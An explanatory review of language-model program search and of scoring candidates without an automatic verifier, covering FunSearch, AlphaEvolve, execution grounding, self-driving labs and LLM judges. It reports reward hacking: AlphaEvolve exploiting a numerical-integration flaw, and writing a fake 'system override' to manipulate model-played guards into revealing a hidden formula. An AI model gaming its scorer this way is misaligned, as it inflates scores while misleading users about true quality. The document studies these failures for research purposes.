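# Program Search on Problems Without an Automatic Verifier

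## The search loop and the score it depends on

In program search, software generates many programs, scores each one by running it, and builds new programs from those that scored best. Genetic programming, the older form, altered code using mutation rules that people wrote by hand. Newer systems use a large language model to alter the code, and they have found new mathematical constructions, faster algorithms and better scheduling rules for data centres. Each of these results depended on a scoring program that someone could write in advance. Usually nobody can write such a program for research ideas, proofs in ordinary language or designs, so the score has to come from something else.

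A *candidate* is a program, idea, proof or design that the search proposes and scores. A *verifier* is a program that always returns the correct score or verdict on a stated criterion. A *substitute evaluator* is a language model, tournament or person used when there is no verifier. *True quality* is what the user wants from a candidate, as distinct from its score.

### How the loop runs

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, described FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that has the loop in a simple form. The user supplies a function called "evaluate", which takes a candidate solution and returns a number, and a starting program, which can be trivial. One turn of the loop then goes like this:

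1. The system draws two programs from a database, favouring high scorers, and puts them in a prompt in order of score, the worse one labelled version 0 and the better one version 1.
2. It adds the bare heading of a version 2, and the language model writes the body.
3. An evaluator runs the new program on fixed inputs and scores the output. It discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or produces something invalid.
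4. The surviving program enters the database with its score, and later prompts can draw on it.

All the improvement comes from what the system puts in the prompt, because the model is not trained on the problem. FunSearch used roughly a million samples. To keep a run from getting stuck on one poor approach, Romera-Paredes and colleagues split the database into "islands" that evolved separately. Every four hours they emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with the best program from a surviving island.

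FunSearch's best-known test was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points, on a grid with three values per coordinate, such that no three points lie on a line. Large sets are hard to find, but a program can easily check one by testing the triples and counting the points. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, in only 4 of 140 runs. The other 136 runs used computing time but did no other harm, because the check was exact and nobody could mistake their output for a record.

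*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor to FunSearch that keeps the loop but edits whole files instead of a single function. It can optimize several scores at once, and with stronger models it needs thousands of samples, not millions. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which had stood for 56 years. A scheduling rule it wrote recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (InfoQ, 2026) reported its release to all Google Cloud customers, who write the evaluator themselves and run it on their own machines. *CodeEvolve* (2025), one of the open versions, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

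Writing the evaluator can take more work than one would expect from the loop. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and usually needed no more than a few hours to set up each one. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort to discover which constraints and rewards led the system to valid solutions.

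In the search loop, the score determines which earlier programs enter the next prompt, and the prompt usually displays the score too. *DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) tested these two uses separately on five tasks. Hiding the scores made little difference; on a hexagon-packing task, the result went from 0.972 to 0.970. Choosing the past programs at random, while still showing their scores, lowered that result to 0.786, and results on the other four tasks also got worse. The evaluator therefore guides the search mainly by determining which programs the model sees next. On this evidence, a substitute evaluator need not produce meaningful numbers, as long as it ranks the candidates roughly correctly.

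The simplest search, *best-of-N*, has no loop. The system draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Novikov and colleagues ran something close to this as a control, giving the model the same initial program every time instead of earlier successes. The full loop did better on both problems they tried.

*Selection pressure* is how strongly a search favours high scorers. It grows with the number of candidates and rounds: the best of 1,000 candidates has passed a harsher filter than the best of 4. FunSearch also has an explicit dial for it. The system groups programs that have identical scores on every input, and picks group $i$, with overall score $s_i$, with probability

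$$P_i \propto \exp(s_i / T),$$

where $T$ is a "temperature". At $T = 1$ a group that scores two points above another is about 7 times as likely to supply a parent, and at $T = 0.5$ about 55 times. FunSearch lowers $T$ as an island fills up and then resets it, so each island alternates between loose and strict selection.

### Choosing parents and certifying the winner

The search uses the score to choose the parents of the next candidates. At the end, the score also certifies the winner, which means it gives the user grounds to believe that the result is as good as it looks. In the matrix problem, one check served both purposes. The evaluator rounded every entry of a proposed solution to the nearest integer or half-integer, so a solution that passed was exactly right, not just right to within a small numerical error.

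Even when everything is code, one method often guides the search and another confirms the result. Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to speed up FlashAttention, a routine central to most language models. They compared each edited version with the original on random inputs, which is quick and catches most mistakes. Agreement on random inputs doesn't establish agreement on every input, so human experts confirmed the final version before the team counted its 32% speed-up as a result. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's customers, describes the same division as common practice, with a less demanding method guiding the search and a more demanding one confirming the best candidates.

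In *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (late 2026), AI agents design prefetchers, the circuits that load data into a chip's fast memory before a program requests it. Each agent uses its own metric, while a separate engine computes the official score and records how well the agent's metric agreed with it. The agent that coordinates the others cannot look up the offline official scores.

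An evaluator can be good at guiding a search but bad at certifying its final answer, or the reverse. A scorer that picks the better of two candidates 70% of the time, with errors that follow no pattern, will improve the population over hundreds of choices of parent because its mistakes partly cancel. It is poor at certifying one final answer, because a single mistake makes the result wrong. A checker that can only pass or fail a complete proof is very valuable for judging a finished proof, but it fails nearly every early attempt, so the search has no way to favour the more promising ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put proof generation outside FunSearch's scope because they saw no clear way to supply a rich enough score.

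### Why a verifier may be missing

In design, the criterion is taste. Whether a page layout is attractive depends on how people respond to it, and no later measurement could show that everyone who disliked it was wrong. A substitute evaluator can at best match people's judgments, and people disagree with each other.

Research ideas are different because a proposed method either beats the existing one or doesn't, but finding out is slow or costly. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, note that evaluating one idea may take months, and their own work shows what can go wrong with a quicker test. They searched for programs that could solve large puzzles in 3-SAT, a standard family of logic puzzles. One search started from a solver that could handle 453 variables and scored candidates only on puzzles with 320. After 62 new designs, the best solver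 still handled only 453, probably because the starting solver was already so good at the smaller size that it left little difference for the score to measure. With an expert's scoring formula that predicted performance at 2,000 variables, one run reached 2,560 variables and another only 640. Zhang and colleagues add that research goals are often unclear and shift as understanding grows, so research ideas share some of design's difficulty.

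A proof is either valid or not, but a conventional program can't check one written in English mixed with symbols. *Formalisation* solves this problem, when it succeeds, by rewriting the proof in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. Georgiev and colleagues looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, over finite number systems that each have a prime number of elements. They scored AlphaEvolve on the average size of its sets across many primes, which was enough to guide the search but could not establish a result for all primes. Deep Think, a reasoning model, then wrote proofs in prose. In three dimensions, another system, AlphaProof, translated such a proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof used elliptic curves and AlphaProof, as it stood in 2025, could not formalise it, so the mathematicians checked it by hand, as they did in five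 dimensions. Where formalisation does work, a search can rely on it heavily. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) pairs teams of agents with formal checks to improve quantum algorithms.

These differences affect how well anyone can test a substitute evaluator. For research ideas and proofs, someone can pay to establish the truth about a sample of candidates, then count the substitute's mistakes. For taste, the substitute can only be compared with other opinions, because there is no independent answer.

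### A score that rises without the quality

A *judge* is a language model that scores or compares candidates, and a *rater* is a person who does the same. Either may use a *rubric*, a list of separate requirements for marking a candidate. Suppose a researcher wants a better abstract for a paper about computer memory and sets up a loop where one model rewrites the abstract and a judge marks it out of ten. The rubric asks for a clear problem, a named method, a concrete result and a statement of why it matters. The judge is given only the abstract. True quality here is the mark that readers who know the paper would give the abstract for how well it conveys the paper's findings. All figures in this example are invented.

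| Round | What has changed in the abstract | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One vague sentence about a caching method that "performs better" | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | It names the method and reports 12% fewer cache misses on six of eight workloads | 6 | 7 |
| 15 | It adds "novel", "principled" and a sentence on broad significance | 8 | 7 |
| 40 | It drops "on six of eight workloads", a phrase the judge had marked down as a weakness | 9 | 4 |

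Up to round 5, the judge works as the researcher hoped. Between rounds 5 and 15, the score rises by two points, but the abstract gets no better for readers. This is *empty optimisation*, a rising score with no change in true quality. By round 40, the abstract claims something the paper doesn't support. *Drift* is the movement of candidates towards what the evaluator rewards and away from what the user wanted.

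The scores run 3, 6, 8, 9 and don't show where the quality stopped rising. Someone who stopped at round 5 would have praised the judge, so it wasn't simply a bad one. After that round, the selection pressure on its scores increased. A reader checking the final version would catch the false claim, but could recover the round 5 version only if the database had kept it.

Code can fail in the same way when it tests something slightly different from what the user meant. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes needed a function to be positive everywhere but had the evaluator test it only at a finite set of points. The search exploited such gaps between the test and the requirement, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". *AgentDiscover* (2026), a comparison of recent search systems, reports that the original evaluator for one signal-processing task permitted *reward hacking*, high scores won through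 a flaw in the scoring. Those scores were excluded, and the systems were rerun with a corrected evaluator. A programmer can find a flaw in code and fix it once, but it is harder to list the habits of a judge that a search could exploit.

### Four views of what should supply the score

Some researchers think a search should run only against a check that a computer can carry out, which is also Google Cloud's advice to AlphaEvolve users. Where no such check exists, they would build one, by formalisation or by *execution grounding* (carrying out an idea and measuring the result). Others would accept a model as the judge if it is capable and has a careful rubric. Advocates of tournaments distrust absolute scores, so they compare candidates in pairs and convert the wins and losses into an *Elo rating*, which is meaningful only relative to the others in the pool. Still others would leave the scoring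 to people, because the score is supposed to measure what those people want.

Much of the disagreement is about how strongly a search can select on an imperfect score before the score stops tracking quality, and whether systems optimised against a judge have improved or only score better. If several judges make the same mistake on the same candidate, a *shared error*, averaging their scores doesn't remove it. The rest of the disagreement is about particular kinds of candidate: whether the research ideas an evaluator prefers turn out better when someone carries them out, whether a grader can find the errors in a proof written in prose, and whether a model's ratings of designs match people's.

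## First view: search only against a check that can be run

Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's main limitation as the need for a problem where someone can devise an automated evaluator. This excludes tasks that require manual experiments, and in the natural sciences a computer can simulate or automate only some experiments. Those who hold the first view would run a search only if some version of the problem allows such an evaluator.

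AlphaEvolve does let a language model contribute to the score. Some qualities, such as a program's simplicity, are hard to write into an evaluation function, so a user can have a separate model grade them. The grade is either included with the other scores or used to discard candidates that fall short. Novikov and colleagues say they have not optimised the system for model-provided evaluation. They contrast AlphaEvolve with Google's AI Co-Scientist, where both the hypotheses and the criteria for judging them are written in ordinary language. They say that scoring with code largely avoids the false statements that language models produce, which lets the search run for many steps.

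Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* is firmer. It tells customers to compute scores deterministically, so that the same results always get the same score, and not to leave the calculation to a language model. The model that writes the programs can still use text feedback. In Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, the evaluator returns error logs that go into later prompts, but the search maximizes a single number that code computes.

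The view allows people to check the final result. Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, on work in theoretical computer science, accepts either a computation or a human expert as confirmation that a result is correct. The search can't adapt to the blind spots of an expert who checks only the final result, as it could if the expert scored every candidate.

### The argument against substitutes

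The case for refusing substitute evaluators has four steps:

1. A search tries hundreds or thousands of candidates and builds on those that score highest.
2. If the evaluator gives high scores to some bad candidates, a long search will probably find them.
3. This has happened even when mathematicians wrote the evaluator in code and could state exactly what they wanted.
4. A language model or a person makes more mistakes than code does, and nobody can list them in advance, so a search against a substitute should go wrong sooner.

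The longer a search runs, the more likely it is to produce a candidate that exploits a flaw in the evaluator. If one candidate in 1,000 does so, the chance of drawing at least one is 0.4% with four candidates and 63% with 1,000. The risk is higher still in a loop, because the first exploit gets a high score and becomes a parent of later candidates.

Georgiev and colleagues ran into this on the first problem they gave AlphaEvolve. They wanted a function that overlaps heavily with a shifted copy of itself, for every shift between 0 and 1. The evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which samples a function at many points and adds up the results. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always found a highly irregular one for which the estimate was wrong and the score impossibly high. If they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with steps of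 fixed width, because the overlap could then be computed exactly, leaving no approximation to exploit.

A search can also miss the user's aim without exploiting any flaw in the code. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and asked in the prompt for a construction that worked on a square grid of any size. But the search selected programs by their score, and the evaluator tested only grids whose side length was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for those sizes, while the program they examined performed unevenly on the others.

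With enough care, a programmer can close such gaps. One of the 67 problems asks for the largest solid object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors that the mathematicians couldn't control, so they wrote their own check. It moved the object in very small steps and counted only the parts that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. They estimate the volume of their best object at 1.84 and can guarantee at least 1.81. The better of two earlier proposals has an estimated volume of 1.77.

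To counter reward hacking, Google Cloud recommends a penalty of −10,000 or worse for programs that fail a correctness test, which helps only with failures that someone thought to test for. The same guidance recommends partial credit, such as a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four tests out of five, so that the search can favor programs that are close to correct. This speeds up the search but also keeps incorrect programs in the population, where they can become parents.

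### Does a softer evaluator do worse?

The fourth step of the argument is a prediction. Georgiev and colleagues have some direct evidence on it from two experiments in which they used language models as part of the scoring.

One was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about a particular door. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and the player may ask two yes/no questions, which AlphaEvolve had to write. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

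Within minutes AlphaEvolve found questions that should logically win $110 every time. They scored only $83 because the models playing the guards couldn't reliably follow a question like "if I asked you whether this is true, would you say yes?" Clearer wording raised the score to $94. AlphaEvolve then turned to manipulation, and its final version scored the full $110 by announcing a system override and ordering the guard to tell the truth. A search selecting on that score would discard the correct solution and keep the attack on the scoring.

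In the other experiment, AlphaEvolve had to identify a hidden mathematical function, partly by sending simple questions to a model that had the answer. It evolved questions that tricked the model into revealing the formula. The team then restricted the replies to "yes" or "no", which worked better, although the model still often gave wrong answers.

These results support the argument but don't settle it. Scoring one set of puzzle questions took 72 model calls, so the team used very cheap models. A more capable model might have understood the honest question, and then the attack would have gained nothing. The guards also weren't shown the whole strategy and asked whether it solved the puzzle, as a judge would be. A judge that saw the fake override might well have rejected it. Unlike code, which applies a condition exactly as written, a judge can sometimes see that a candidate meets the condition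 but defeats the purpose of the task.

Failures in a check written in code are often easier to notice than failures in a judge. Georgiev and colleagues realized something was wrong when they saw an impossibly high score. A judge that marks out of ten never returns an impossible score, so a search can exploit it for a long time before anyone notices.

The fourth step is therefore a reasonable default. It is well supported for weak models that the candidates can address directly, but it needs testing for capable judges. The argument is also weaker for a judge that can only reject candidates, an option in AlphaEvolve. A candidate that fools such a judge stays in the search, but code still computes its score.

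### Running research ideas as experiments

On this view, a problem that a program can't check should be changed until it can. Proofs can be formalised, and research ideas can be tested by carrying them out, which is called execution grounding. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried execution grounding on language model research in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. In earlier studies, people had carried out ideas written by models and found that many convincing ones did not work.

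The experiments use two tasks. In the pre-training task, an idea is any change to the code that trains a small language model from scratch, and the aim is to reach a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible. In the post-training task, an idea is a change to the code that trains an existing model of 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. The score is the model's accuracy on a validation set, which contains problems kept out of the training data. The starting point is GRPO, a standard algorithm for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

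Each idea starts as a short description in English. A language model writes ten versions of the code change and can revise each one up to twice if it doesn't fit the existing code. The automated executor takes the first version that fits, finds free processors, runs the training and returns the score. Pre-training runs would otherwise differ greatly in length, so during the search every run lasted 25 minutes and the score was the reciprocal of the final error. The researchers measured the time to the target only for the best solution.

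The search begins with a batch of new ideas, 50 for post-training and 80 for pre-training. In each later round, the model writes part of the batch by combining the strengths of earlier ideas that beat the baseline. For the rest, it sees a random sample of earlier ideas and has to propose something completely different. The split starts at half and half and shifts towards combination as the search goes on. Within ten rounds, the search had found these results:

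| | Post-training accuracy | Pre-training time |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best result of the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for post-training comes from students in a Stanford course who had the same task and time budget. The human result for pre-training comes from a public leaderboard where people had been competing to cut training time, and the best entry there is about nine times as fast as the search's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the winning post-training method by round 2, mostly by removing two standard parts of GRPO and precisely tuning the settings. Claude Opus 4.5 found the pre-training recipe in round 9.

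In both tasks, and for all three models tested, the average idea that changed the algorithm did worse than the baseline. Running the ideas separated the few good ones from the rest. In a separate test without a search loop, the best of 50 ideas from Sonnet reached 60.4% on post-training, achieving more than half of the eventual gain over the baseline.

Si and colleagues compared the loop with best-of-N only once, using GPT-5 on the pre-training task. The two methods did about equally well with 80 ideas each, but the loop was clearly ahead at 160 and 240, so GPT-5 was learning something from the earlier results. But over the full ten rounds, only Opus kept finding better ideas, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early. A reliable check can't make a model propose better ideas, even though it can identify the best one in a batch.

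The researchers also used the executor's scores to train a model, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning. On the post-training task, the average score of its ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, counting failed runs as zero, but the best score in each round fluctuated with no clear upward trend. On the pre-training task, versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 of 128 near the end. Ideas that followed longer reasoning had failed to run more often, and the model's reasoning became much shorter over the training. This was a kind of drift, even though the score was a real measurement, because the reward favoured ideas that reliably ran and the researchers wanted one outstanding idea.

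Running the ideas didn't rule out exploitation either. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, called a token, from the tokens before it. Several times during early development, an idea changed the model in a way that leaked information about later tokens into its predictions. This lowered the measured error without the model learning anything useful. Si and colleagues fixed this with a test in which the model predicts one token at a time, without access to later tokens. They also kept the post-training validation code in a separate file that the executor could not change.

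The 69.4% is the highest of several hundred scores on the same validation set, so luck probably accounts for some of it. The researchers did not test whether the winning ideas work with larger models or other datasets. A low score can also come from bad code rather than a bad idea. When GPT-5 wrote the code for Sonnet's post-training ideas, only 42% of them ran, compared with 84% when Sonnet wrote the code itself.

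### Closing the loop in a laboratory

In other sciences, testing an idea means doing a physical experiment. In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses each experiment, robots carry it out, and the measurements determine what comes next. The approach is older than today's language models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a mobile robot that ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days and achieved a sixfold improvement in a photocatalyst, a material that uses light to drive a reaction.

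*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately simple experiment. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water, and an instrument measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. The aim was to match a target mixture within the instrument's stated error. Each run made 48 mixtures in about four hours without human intervention. The team compared Claude Opus 5 with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to pick the most promising next test. Opus matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimisation took 21 and 34 for the first two and never matched the third. The prompt called the quantities only x and y, so Opus couldn't use knowledge of colour. The test was small, with one run per method on each target, but it shows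 a language model choosing experiments well when a measurement supplies the score.

A much larger project connected GPT-5 to the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to lower the cost of making protein without living cells. The process uses a mixture of many interacting ingredients. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* explains that small changes to the mixture matter, but that it isn't always obvious whether they will help or hurt. A judge, whether a model or a person, therefore can't reliably rank recipes by reading them. The system ran 36,000 experiments over six months, according to R&D World, and brought the cost of a standard test protein down to $422 per gram. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a cost 40% lower than the previous best, with 27% more protein per litre.

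Some systems use the laboratory for more than tuning a recipe. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) describes GALILEO, a system that searches for peptides (short chains of amino acids) that could serve as drugs. GALILEO uses laboratory results to revise its choice of biological target, its molecular designs and its hypotheses about how those designs work, and to choose which tests to run next.

A physical measurement isn't strictly a verifier, because repeating it gives a slightly different reading. In one of Qin's runs, Opus concluded that the remaining error was only noise and used simulations to plan further mixtures, which brought no improvement. If the remaining error is only noise, a search that keeps selecting the best readings is selecting lucky ones. One safeguard is to judge success by a result withheld from the search. *OPERA* (2026), a system for optical experiments, does this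 with a reference measurement that is hidden from the agent making the decisions. It also gives the agent detailed feedback on physical conditions that a single score can leave out.

### What a runnable check costs

Experiments take time and money. Qin's robot took about five minutes per mixture. At that rate, the million or so samples that FunSearch used would take one robot nine and a half years, while a thousand would take three and a half days. Many experiments take far longer, so laboratory search is practical only with methods that learn from few candidates. Experiments on computers can be expensive too. In Si's reinforcement learning, each batch of 128 pre-training ideas used 1,024 graphics processors. Mistakes also do more harm in a laboratory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or put people at risk.

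Some methods reduce the number of full checks a search needs. AlphaEvolve can put candidates through increasingly hard tests and drop the weak ones early. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) lets an agent run up to ten of its own analyses for each formal evaluation, and even a failed evaluation uses up part of the budget. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes a simulated copy of the laboratory in which agents can rehearse their protocols. All of these help only if the substitute test agrees well enough with the full check. In the search for 3-SAT solvers, a test on smaller puzzles had stopped separating good designs from bad.

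AlphaEvolve's data-centre scheduler shows how to test that agreement. The search scored scheduling rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the best rule on recent workloads the search had not used, and measured its results across Google's machines after deployment. These measurements agreed with the simulator's results. Few fields can test their results so directly, because few have such complete records or can try a new rule on the whole system.

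A less obvious drawback is that the search now answers a narrower question. In Qin's task, two mixtures can absorb the same amount of light at the three measured wavelengths but differ at others, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee the same colour. This matters more in medicine. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that a better result in a laboratory test doesn't show that a treatment works in patients. Someone also has to interpret what the instruments record. *MatOS* (2026) cites a 2026 correction to the study of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes new inorganic materials. The correction concerned which materials the laboratory had made and whether they were new.

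Si and colleagues scored ideas only on whether they worked, and they list novelty and interest as qualities they left out. A researcher choosing what to work on cares about both, but an experiment can't measure either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the same gap in laboratories, where a system can follow its protocol, measure correctly, reason consistently and still be investigating the wrong question.

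## Second view: a language model can do the scoring

A person can describe what would make a research question interesting, and a language model can apply the description. On the second view, that is enough to run a search. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, call this a move from "computable metrics" to "describable qualities". They accept that a model's single overall score for a candidate is unstable, so they first split the goal into requirements that a judge can mark as met or not met.

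People also agree more about small questions than about overall marks. In *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), three experts assessed five language models' answers to 50 instructions. They first gave each answer a mark from 1 to 5, then answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether each hotel review in a list was only one sentence long. The experts' agreement on which of two answers was better had a kappa of 0.28 with the overall marks and 0.53 with the yes-or-no questions, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4's answers to the questions matched the experts' majority answer 89% of the time and cost $19, compared with $1,416 for the experts.

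A model can also write the rubric's questions. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) used rubrics for medical questions as rewards in training. Model-written rubrics worked better than a judge's direct verdict for all three models tested, and about as well as physicians' rubrics for two of them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) argues that rubrics extend the older method, because an exact check is formally a rubric with one requirement. However, a judge applying a rubric makes mistakes, unlike an exact check.

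### How MADE works

Zhao and colleagues built a system called MADE (Multi-Agent Decomposed Evolution), in which language models fill three roles: decomposer, creator and judge. A run goes like this:

1. The decomposer turns the user's request into a list of requirements. "Is this chart good?" becomes questions such as "Is the chart a scatter plot?" and "Does it have a title?"
2. The creator writes four candidates.
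3. If the candidates are code, the system runs them, so that the judge sees the chart and not the program. It drops any that produce nothing.
4. The judge marks each requirement 1 or 0 and writes comments on what is wrong.
5. The system copies the best candidates into the next generation unchanged and selects the top half as parents. The creator revises each parent with the judge's comments in front of it.
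6. The loop repeats for three rounds, or until a candidate meets every requirement.

If there are $k$ requirements and $v_i$ is the judge's mark on the $i$-th, the fitness of a candidate is

$$g(v) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i,$$

the number of requirements met divided by the number listed. A candidate that meets six out of eight scores 0.75. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which evolves a rubric from a single query, scores answers with the same formula.

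MADE used GPT-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model, as the creator and the stronger GPT-4o as the judge. Apart from the score, the main difference from FunSearch is that the judge writes comments on what the creator should fix. In FunSearch, the model has to work out why one program beat another.

### Who gave the final mark?

Zhao and colleagues tested MADE on four benchmarks. DevAI has small AI development projects, InFoBench has instructions with several constraints, and MatPlotBench has charts to draw with code. BigGen covers abilities such as reasoning and planning.

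| Benchmark | Measure | Before evolution | After evolution | Final grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI | Requirements met | 48.5% | 61.9% | Not named |
| InFoBench, hard set | Answers that meet every requirement | 72% | 95% | Not named |
| MatPlotBench | Similarity to a reference chart, 0–100 | 46.2 | 59.9 | The judge |
| BigGen | Average mark, 1–5 | 4.28 | 4.90 | The judge |

On MatPlotBench and BigGen, the judge that guided the search also graded the winner. The gains therefore show that the loop can raise the judge's score, but not how much of the increase reflects better output. The MatPlotBench result is slightly stronger evidence, because judging a chart's similarity to a reference is different from judging whether it meets a list of requirements. Zhao and colleagues don't name the grader for DevAI and InFoBench, so the same problem may apply there.

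The "before" figures also measure different things. For DevAI, the figure is the score of the best of the first four candidates, so the search had already done a small best-of-N. For the other three, it is the score of a single attempt by a base model, so some of the gain may come from having several candidates to choose from.

Zhao and colleagues also compare MADE's 61.9% on DevAI with 39.9% for GPT-Pilot, the best of three existing coding systems. The 39.9% matches a figure in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced DevAI. That figure came from a model-based judge that could open the project's files. Three human experts, after long discussion, put GPT-Pilot at only 29.0%. The same judge scored OpenHands, another of the three systems, 2 points too low. The judge's error changes with the system under test and can reach 11 points, uncomfortably close to the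 13 points that MADE gained from evolution. The older systems also ran on GPT-4o, not GPT-4.1-nano, so the comparison mixes a change of method with a change of model.

On DevAI, the share of projects in which MADE met every requirement fell from 3.64% to 1.82% during evolution. DevAI has 55 projects, so this is a fall from two to one, which could easily be chance. But the loop copies its best candidates forward unchanged, so a finished project should stay finished. Unless the two figures come from separate runs, the judge's scores must have conflicted with the final grader's, or with each other, at least once. Evolution added 13 points of partial credit but didn't increase the number of finished projects, which a user would probably care about most.

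InFoBench is the most favourable case for MADE. Its requirements come from the instruction, so an answer that meets them all does most of what the user asked. But the 95% depends heavily on the grader's accuracy. Hard instructions have 6.3 requirements on average. If a grader judged each requirement correctly 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would judge the whole set correctly for only about 88% of answers. The benchmark also doesn't measure truthfulness.

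MADE's selection pressure was weak in all of these tests. It kept the top half of four candidates for three rounds, so each run had at most 13 candidates, while FunSearch used about a million. Maheswaran, Lakhani and colleagues found in *Squeeze Evolve* that repeated evolution without a verifier or other outside correction collapses towards a narrow range of answers. Three rounds are too few to tell whether MADE would do the same.

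### A search with the true score hidden

A better test would let a judge guide the search and have something else score the result. Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, did this with WebShop, a simulated online shop in which an AI agent has to buy a product that fits a request. The search rewrote the program that directs the agent. The judge saw records of what each program did but never its true score, which the researchers looked up afterwards. They ran each condition five times, for 40 rounds each time.

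The researchers compared three ways of scoring. In the first, the model that wrote the programs also rated them. In the second, a separate judge used a fixed rubric. In the third, they evolved the judge on clothing purchases with known scores, then froze it and used it to guide a search on other kinds of products.

| What guided the search | True score at the start | True score at the end | True score on new tasks |
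|---|---|---|---|
| The program writer's own ratings | 0.304 | 0.614 | 0.626 |
| Judge with a fixed rubric | 0.306 | 0.697 | 0.701 |
| Evolved judge | 0.315 | 0.780 | 0.792 |

This is much stronger evidence for the second view than MADE's results. Search guided by a judge with an ordinary rubric more than doubled a score that the judge had no access to, and the gain carried over to tasks not used in the search. However, WebShop suits a rubric unusually well because its true score also gives partial credit for each requirement that a purchase meets.

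One purchase shows why the evolved judge did better. The request was for an ivory and blue rug, 2 ft 3 in by 6 ft, for under $130. The agent paid $100 for a rug that met every requirement except size, which earned a true score of 0.83. The fixed-rubric judge gave the purchase 0.32 and listed both price and size as faults. The evolved judge gave it 0.83 and listed only the size.

Teng and colleagues then removed the language model from the evolved judge, leaving only its code. The code predicted scores just as well as the full judge on clothing purchases not used to develop the judge, with an average error of 0.115 compared with 0.117. Evolving the judge had therefore produced something close to the runnable check that supporters of the first view would have asked for. The judge still needed the language model to write comments.

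### What the comments add

When Zhao and colleagues gave the creator only the numerical score, without the judge's comments, MADE's mark on MatPlotBench fell from 59.9 to 54.3. The comments therefore account for about two fifths of MADE's gain over a single attempt. But the same judge wrote the comments and gave the final mark, so some of the 5.6-point difference may come only from the creator adapting to that judge's scoring.

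JET doesn't have that problem, because the true score is independent of the judge. In a separate set of runs with the evolved judge, comments raised the true score from 0.658 to 0.698, and from 0.661 to 0.687 on new tasks. These differences are small, and Teng and colleagues consider them uncertain because each condition had only five runs.

The results do fit another of their findings, that most of the evolved judge's advantage came from the search writing better programs. If the fixed-rubric search had always picked the best program it produced, its average would have risen only from 0.697 to 0.705, closing about a tenth of the gap with the evolved judge. Better scores help the search write better programs by letting it choose better starting points, but they don't show what to change, as a comment can. That may be why hiding the scores from the prompts made little difference in Jiang and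 colleagues' tests.

A wrong comment can do harm in the same way. After the false complaint about the rug's price, the next rewrite might change something that already worked.

### Consistent marks and correct marks

*Reliability* is how consistently a judge marks the same candidate, and *validity* is how well its marks measure what the user wants. Zhao and colleagues tested the reliability of MADE's judge by rescaling chart images and adding noise to them, then having the judge mark each chart five times. The intraclass correlation was 0.93, which means that roughly 93% of the variation in marks came from differences between charts rather than from repeated marking of the same chart. The correlation was 0.90 when they instead made the judge's output more random. Their statistics imply that each test covered only about 15 charts.

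In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied seven methods for evolving agents' prompts, skills and memories, across six models and more than 10 million model calls. They found that these searches often stall because the scores are too noisy to identify real improvements, even when the model proposes them. MADE's judge was less consistent on poor charts than on good ones, so its scores are probably noisiest in the early rounds.

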